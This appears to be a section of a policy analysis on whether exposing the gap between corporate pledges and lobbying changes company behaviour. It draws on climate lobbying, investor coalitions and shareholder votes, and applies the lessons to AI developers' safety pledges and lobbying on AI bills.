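A company that intends to keep a costly promise has a good reason to want a law that imposes the same cost on its competitors. Anthropic writes in its policy that third-party oversight of all the leading developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulatory input.

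Williams and Freund concluded that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for strong regulation than it was doing at the time. Amodei later promised to support laws with speed limits, which brings the company closer to what its own argument requires. DeepMind's chief executive has made the same argument, but it has had little visible effect on Google's lobbying.

Companies seem most willing to support a law when it would cost them little. Salesforce, Microsoft and Google backed California's climate disclosure bill when, as Meager notes, many American companies already had to report under similar rules elsewhere. In 2021, 400 American businesses publicly supported President Biden's target of cutting emissions 50% by 2030, which by itself required nothing of them. Support also isn't proof of sincerity. The motives Innes and Sam list include encouraging tighter standards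 to raise rivals' costs, which would suit a company that already meets them.

GM opposed a rule that would have bound every competitor because it was losing money on electric cars and faced a 35% quota almost at once. A company can sincerely make a pledge for 2035 and still oppose an industry-wide timetable that it can't meet. OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 only after the Hugging Face break-in, when it had something to gain from binding its rivals.

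### Where the public record runs out

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company made a pledge to forestall a law or sincerely dislikes the law. The Business Roundtable's statement is consistent with either explanation. A legislator could test this by offering the kind of policy the company says it prefers, with equally strict requirements, and seeing whether the company accepts. Otherwise the evidence would have to come from internal documents.

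Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is even harder to explain, because it fits three of the possible motives. A company that made the pledge in order to prevent a law would lose interest once the threat faded, and Anthropic itself cited the political climate. A company that valued its freedom to change course would drop the pledge as stronger models made a pause more likely and more expensive. A company that wanted its rivals bound might give up a pledge that none of them would match. Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts against the first motive, but no public evidence distinguishes between the other two. The stated reasons also differ, since the policy is based on a "collective action problem" while Karnofsky wrote that he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem.

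Anthropic's new policy contains a possible test of whether competition was the real obstacle. The company promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are worse. If either situation arises and Anthropic delays, competition probably was the real obstacle. But Anthropic will decide whether the conditions hold, and it admits that it often won't have the information to know.

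## Whether exposing the gap changes what companies do

Outsiders can press a company to close the gap between its pledges and its lobbying without knowing why the gap exists. On climate, most of this pressure comes from investors. A pension fund sees a poor InfluenceMap score, raises it with the company's managers and, if they do nothing, files a resolution for other shareholders to vote on. The resolution usually asks the company to review its trade associations. The company may then press an association to change its position, disagree with it in public or leave.

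Unilever, the consumer goods company, has taken most of these steps. Investors raised climate lobbying with it in 2023, according to Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2025* (2026), and in March 2024 it published a review of 27 associations. By early 2025 it had found no misalignment at 18 of them, up from 13. It also asked Germany's chemical industry association to stop using Unilever's name and logo in marketing. Changemakr reports that Unilever will leave any group that is still misaligned 12 months after a warning.

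Unilever is an easy case, though. It had the highest score in InfluenceMap's lobbying assessment as of May 2025, and it had put its climate plan to a shareholder vote two years before the talks on lobbying. The five associations that improved also have many other members, so Unilever may not have caused the improvement.

### The investors' standard

In March 2022 investors launched the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, which has 14 indicators for judging how a company manages its lobbying. The Swedish pension fund AP7, BNP Paribas Asset Management, the Church of England Pensions Board and the consultancy Chronos Sustainability developed it. InfluenceMap sat on the advisory committee, according to Chronos's *New Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying*. The policy brief by Sullivan and colleagues came out of the same project, and Sullivan runs Chronos. Jessop (2022)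 reported that investors managing $130 trillion considered lobbying against climate action contrary to their interests, and that companies that lagged behind risked a shareholder vote.

ISS-Corporate's *Climate Lobbying* sorts the standard's requirements into four groups. A company should publicly promise to align all its lobbying with the 1.5°C goal and make someone responsible for checking it. It should report every year on its lobbying and on what it did about any misalignment, and publish details such as its payments to each association.

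Climate Action 100+ uses three measures from InfluenceMap to assess how a company and its associations lobby, how accurately the company reports this, and how well it handles associations that contradict its position. In 2024, 69 of the coalition's 165 target companies were reporting on their efforts to manage such associations, according to InfluenceMap's *Climate Action 100+ Target Companies and Climate Policy Engagement* (2025). Only 1% gave a detailed and accurate account of their lobbying.

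InfluenceMap found that most of the largest companies report something about their climate lobbying, but disclosure is much rarer among listed companies in general. The non-profit Danu Insight used AI to analyse about 250,000 documents from more than 8,500 companies and found that 78% disclosed nothing about their climate lobbying and 75% showed no process for overseeing it, according to Trellis' *‘Profound’ secrecy in corporate climate lobbying exposed in AI-powered study* (2025). "Secrecy" may be too strong a word, because many of these companies are probably too small to lobby on climate at all.

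Companies that disclose their lobbying also don't necessarily lobby responsibly. Delta Air Lines was one of the few companies to get top marks from Danu for both transparency and oversight, yet it opposed the cap on flights at Schiphol airport.

Few companies have decided what to do when an association disagrees with them. S&P Global (2025) examined 12,813 public companies and found that 18% had a programme to align their lobbying with the Paris Agreement, but only 2% had a clear framework for dealing with misaligned associations.

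### Shareholder votes

Shareholder resolutions in the United States are mostly advisory, but governance professionals told Fisch and Robertson (2026) that boards take support of 30% to 35% seriously. In *Proxies for Politics*, their study of political disclosure resolutions at S&P 500 companies from 2014 to 2023, average annual support ranged from about 23% to 38%.

Support for resolutions specifically on climate lobbying has fallen below that level. Median support was 64% in 2021 and 28% in 2024, when nine resolutions came to a vote, according to ISS-Corporate. Keatinge (2025), in *Where Shareholders Stand on Climate*, counted only three votes in 2025, at Bank of America, Mondelez and Verizon, each with between 11% and 16% support.

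Some of the fall probably reflects a change in which resolutions reach a ballot. After 2021 investors withdrew a larger share of them, perhaps because companies had agreed to their requests, which would leave votes mainly at companies that refused. Politics matters too. In Trellis' *Investors push for more disclosure on corporate lobbying* (2024), Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management, which files such resolutions, blamed "anti-ESG bullying". She meant American states' threats to stop doing business with fund managers who support environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures.

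Westcott (2026) estimates in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* that the number of shareholder resolutions on environmental and social topics fell 32% in 2026, to the lowest in more than ten years. Investors filed 38 requests for lobbying disclosure in 2025. In 2026 these requests were no longer among the ten most common types of resolution, so there were at most 19. The SEC also stopped ruling on most disputes over which resolutions a company may leave off its ballot. But companies left off 22% of resolutions, a slightly smaller share than the year before, so exclusions don't explain the decline. Resolutions on political spending still averaged 31.6% support, more than those on any other environmental or social topic.

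Shareholder resolutions on lobbying disclosure achieve more than their vote results suggest, because a company can avoid a vote by agreeing to publish more. Investors have filed over 600 of these resolutions since 2011, of which 13 won majorities and more than 125 ended in settlements, according to Proxy Preview's *New SEC Rules Undermine Lobbying Disclosure Proposals*.

Fisch and Robertson's study also shows investors using a published score. The Center for Political Accountability maintains an index of how well companies disclose political spending, and companies with low scores for their industry were much more likely to receive resolutions associated with the center. The companies that received these resolutions tended to score higher afterwards. Fisch and Robertson don't claim that the resolutions caused this, and companies with low scores also had the most room to improve.

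The investor coalition Climate Action 100+ grew from 225 members in 2017 to more than 700 in 2023, but departures since 2024 had reduced it to just over 600 by July 2025. Republicans in Congress have accused it of being a "climate cartel". Its latest progress report opens with a long legal notice telling members to make their own decisions and not to share non-public information with each other.

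### Reviewing associations and leaving them

The German chemicals and drugs company Bayer assessed 63 associations in its 2023 review and explained each rating, according to edie, a sustainability news site. The chemicals maker LyondellBasell has published a similar review. Investors can compare the companies' own ratings in such reviews with InfluenceMap's.

Some reviews have led companies to leave trade associations. In 2020 BP assessed 30 associations and left three. BP said it quit the Western States Petroleum Association and American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, a refiners' group, over carbon pricing, and the Western Energy Alliance partly over methane rules. Shell and Total had left the refiners' group the year before. Equinor, the Norwegian oil company, later left the Independent Petroleum Association of America over what it called "material misalignment".

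ExxonMobil is the clearest case of a company leaving trade groups after a shareholder vote on its lobbying. In 2021 its shareholders voted for annual reports on whether its lobbying matched the Paris Agreement. In 2022 it left the Independent Petroleum Association, citing differences over climate and other policies, and it has since left the American Exploration & Production Council, according to Argus. The other policy differences mean the vote can't have been the only influence.

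These exits were often from the less important groups. BP stayed in the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers. The energy economist Noah Kaufman called its departures "a small step in the right direction" (Washington Examiner, *BP quits three US lobbying groups over climate policy disagreements*). Total went further in January 2021, when it left the API after finding the two only "partially aligned" (Dunn, 2021, *French energy giant Total to exit influential U.S. industry group*). But Total was later a member of dozens of groups fighting methane rules, which shows how little leaving one group can change.

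Two months after Total left, the API said it supported a carbon price. BP, which had stayed to press for change, took this as progress. Total's exit or BP's pressure from inside may have helped, but JPT's *BP says it will stick with top US oil lobby* notes that the API began to shift as the Biden administration took office. The API had its own reasons to sound more cooperative with a government that wanted climate laws.

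Thomas O'Neill, founder of Danu Insight, advises companies to change their associations rather than leave them. He cites Microsoft, which tried with others to influence the Chamber's lobbying on President Biden's climate legislation. His advice makes sense for a company with real influence, because its departure could leave the most hostile members in control, but staying achieves little if the company never threatens to leave.

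None of the companies above seems to have rejoined a group it left over climate, but other companies have left groups that support climate action. Nestlé quit an alliance on dairy methane, and several large banks have left their sector's main climate group, according to *Nestle quits global alliance on reducing dairy methane emissions* (Alberta Farmer Express).

### Testing for an effect

These cases show companies changing after investors pressed them, but not what they would have done otherwise. To estimate that, *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) compares companies targeted by the investor coalition Climate Action 100+ with other large emitters, before and after the coalition started work on its targets. The coalition chose its first 100 targets mechanically, by their emissions, so investors could not have picked companies that were already about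 to improve. But it later added 61 more at its discretion.

Hastreiter found no effect on climate disclosure or on emissions per unit of output. The targeted companies did adopt more ambitious medium- and long-term targets, but the improvement came mainly from the 61 that investors had picked by hand, some of which may have been ready to do so anyway. Short-term targets did not improve. Hastreiter works for a research centre that supplies data to the coalition, which makes a disappointing result more believable.

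Hastreiter's result implies that investors could widen the gap between pledges and lobbying if they persuade companies to promise more for 2050 while the companies' lobbying stays the same. He didn't measure lobbying, so his study doesn't show whether this happened.

Making climate resolutions easier to get on the ballot doesn't seem to have changed much either. In November 2021 the SEC unexpectedly made it harder for companies to exclude them. Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues (2025) found in *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* that heavy emitters then spent more time talking to the investors behind resolutions, but did not cut their emissions or strengthen their pledges.

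Campaigners may have little effect on what companies say in public. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, used language models to read 52,000 news articles and press releases about 836 large companies. They found no evidence that companies took more public positions after campaign groups targeted them. Companies spoke up when an issue was in the news. Their positions were weakly related to their lobbying spending, so a company that speaks out for climate action may not be lobbying for it.

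None of the three studies measures whether a company's lobbying improved, and no published study seems to isolate the effect of a lobbying score. Such a study would be feasible because InfluenceMap has recently added hundreds of companies to its database, and most of its evidence is public and dated. A researcher could score the new companies' lobbying before and after their profiles appeared, then compare the change with the change at similar companies that InfluenceMap doesn't cover.

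For now, the main claim that pressure improves lobbying comes from InfluenceMap, which credits investors with helping to cut the share of misaligned companies on the coalition's list by 5%, to 23%, in 2024. InfluenceMap has an interest in this conclusion, but it has also published evidence that weakens the claim. One of its staff said in *Climate Positive Investors Are Driving Progress on Corporate Policy Engagement* that better reporting came mostly from companies that already lobbied for science-based policy.

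### Other explanations for Europe

European companies' lobbying improved greatly between 2019 and 2025, while InfluenceMap was scoring it and investors were asking about it. But the EU was also passing its Green Deal laws, which could also explain the improvement. Once a law is in force and a company has invested to comply, it has less reason to fight the law and may want competitors to be bound by it too.

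Another possibility is that companies passed their unpopular requests to trade associations, as e-mc2.gr suggests. This can't fully explain the companies' improvement, because most of the major European associations improved too, though from a much lower level.

The difference between regions also suggests that scores and investor pressure were not enough on their own. Climate Action 100+ applies the same benchmark everywhere, yet it reported that the quality of lobbying disclosure in North America fell by more than 20% in 2025. American companies faced a government hostile to climate policy, and American investors faced political attacks for asking about it. Investor pressure probably works best where governments are already moving in the same direction.

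### Pressure on AI companies

AI has no equivalent of the Global Standard, and investors have a weaker reason to write one. The climate coalition treats climate change as a financial risk, and a fund that owns shares in almost every industry can expect to lose money from it. A fund with large holdings in Alphabet and Meta may expect to profit from light regulation of AI, at least until there is a serious accident.

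Shareholders at the listed developers do ask about AI, though rarely about lobbying. None of the 2026 resolutions on AI that Westcott describes concerned AI bills:

| Company | Subject of the resolution | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Data protection in AI development | 12.3% |
| Alphabet | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | Board oversight of AI | 3.7% |
| Meta | Data protection in AI development | 10.2% |

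Microsoft usually meets its shareholders late in the year, outside the period Westcott covers. Amazon, which also develops AI models, left seven of 13 resolutions off its ballot, including one on responsible AI. An investor group urged votes against the directors responsible, but they evidently kept 90% to 94% support. (Westcott calls these votes "against", but the passage is about how little opposition the directors met.)

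These totals understate support among ordinary shareholders, because founders at Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes. If insiders held 60% of the votes at a company and cast them all against a resolution, 10.2% support would mean that about a quarter of the other votes were in favour. Shareholder requests that such companies publish results separately for each class of share averaged 17.3% support.

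An investor who wants to expose AI lobbying would probably do better to request lobbying disclosure than to file a request about AI safety, because political spending resolutions won far more support in 2026 than any resolution in the table. The investor could ask Alphabet, for example, to list its associations' positions on AI bills next to its own safety commitments.

OpenAI and Anthropic have had few outside shareholders with votes, so this route has hardly existed for them. Listing on a stock market opens it only gradually. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) describes how the governance rules a company adopts when it lists attract more scrutiny as its ownership broadens. A founder can keep control through special shares, and a company incorporated in Texas can refuse resolutions from anyone who owns less than $1 million or 3% of its shares.

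Staff may have more influence at AI companies, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. Two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter contrasting the company's lobbying on SB 1047 with its promises, but OpenAI did not change its position on the bill. Employees have organized on a larger scale over climate. In 2024, nearly 1,000 sustainability professionals pledged to push their employers to lobby for climate policy and to consider leaving associations that obstruct it, according to Changemakr's *Investors and activists demand an end to funding for lobby groups*. AI researchers could make a similar pledge about safety bills.

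Campaigners have so far concentrated on companies' conduct rather than their lobbying. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the company's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally.

The leak of Anthropic's draft federal bill is the best evidence that exposure can change an AI company's lobbying. After the backlash, the company agreed to revise the text, and Amodei promised to support stricter laws. The leak let critics object to the bill's exact wording, which they could not have done with only a company's overall grade in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic also depends on its reputation for safety more than most of its competitors, so the same exposure might have had much less effect on Meta or Google.
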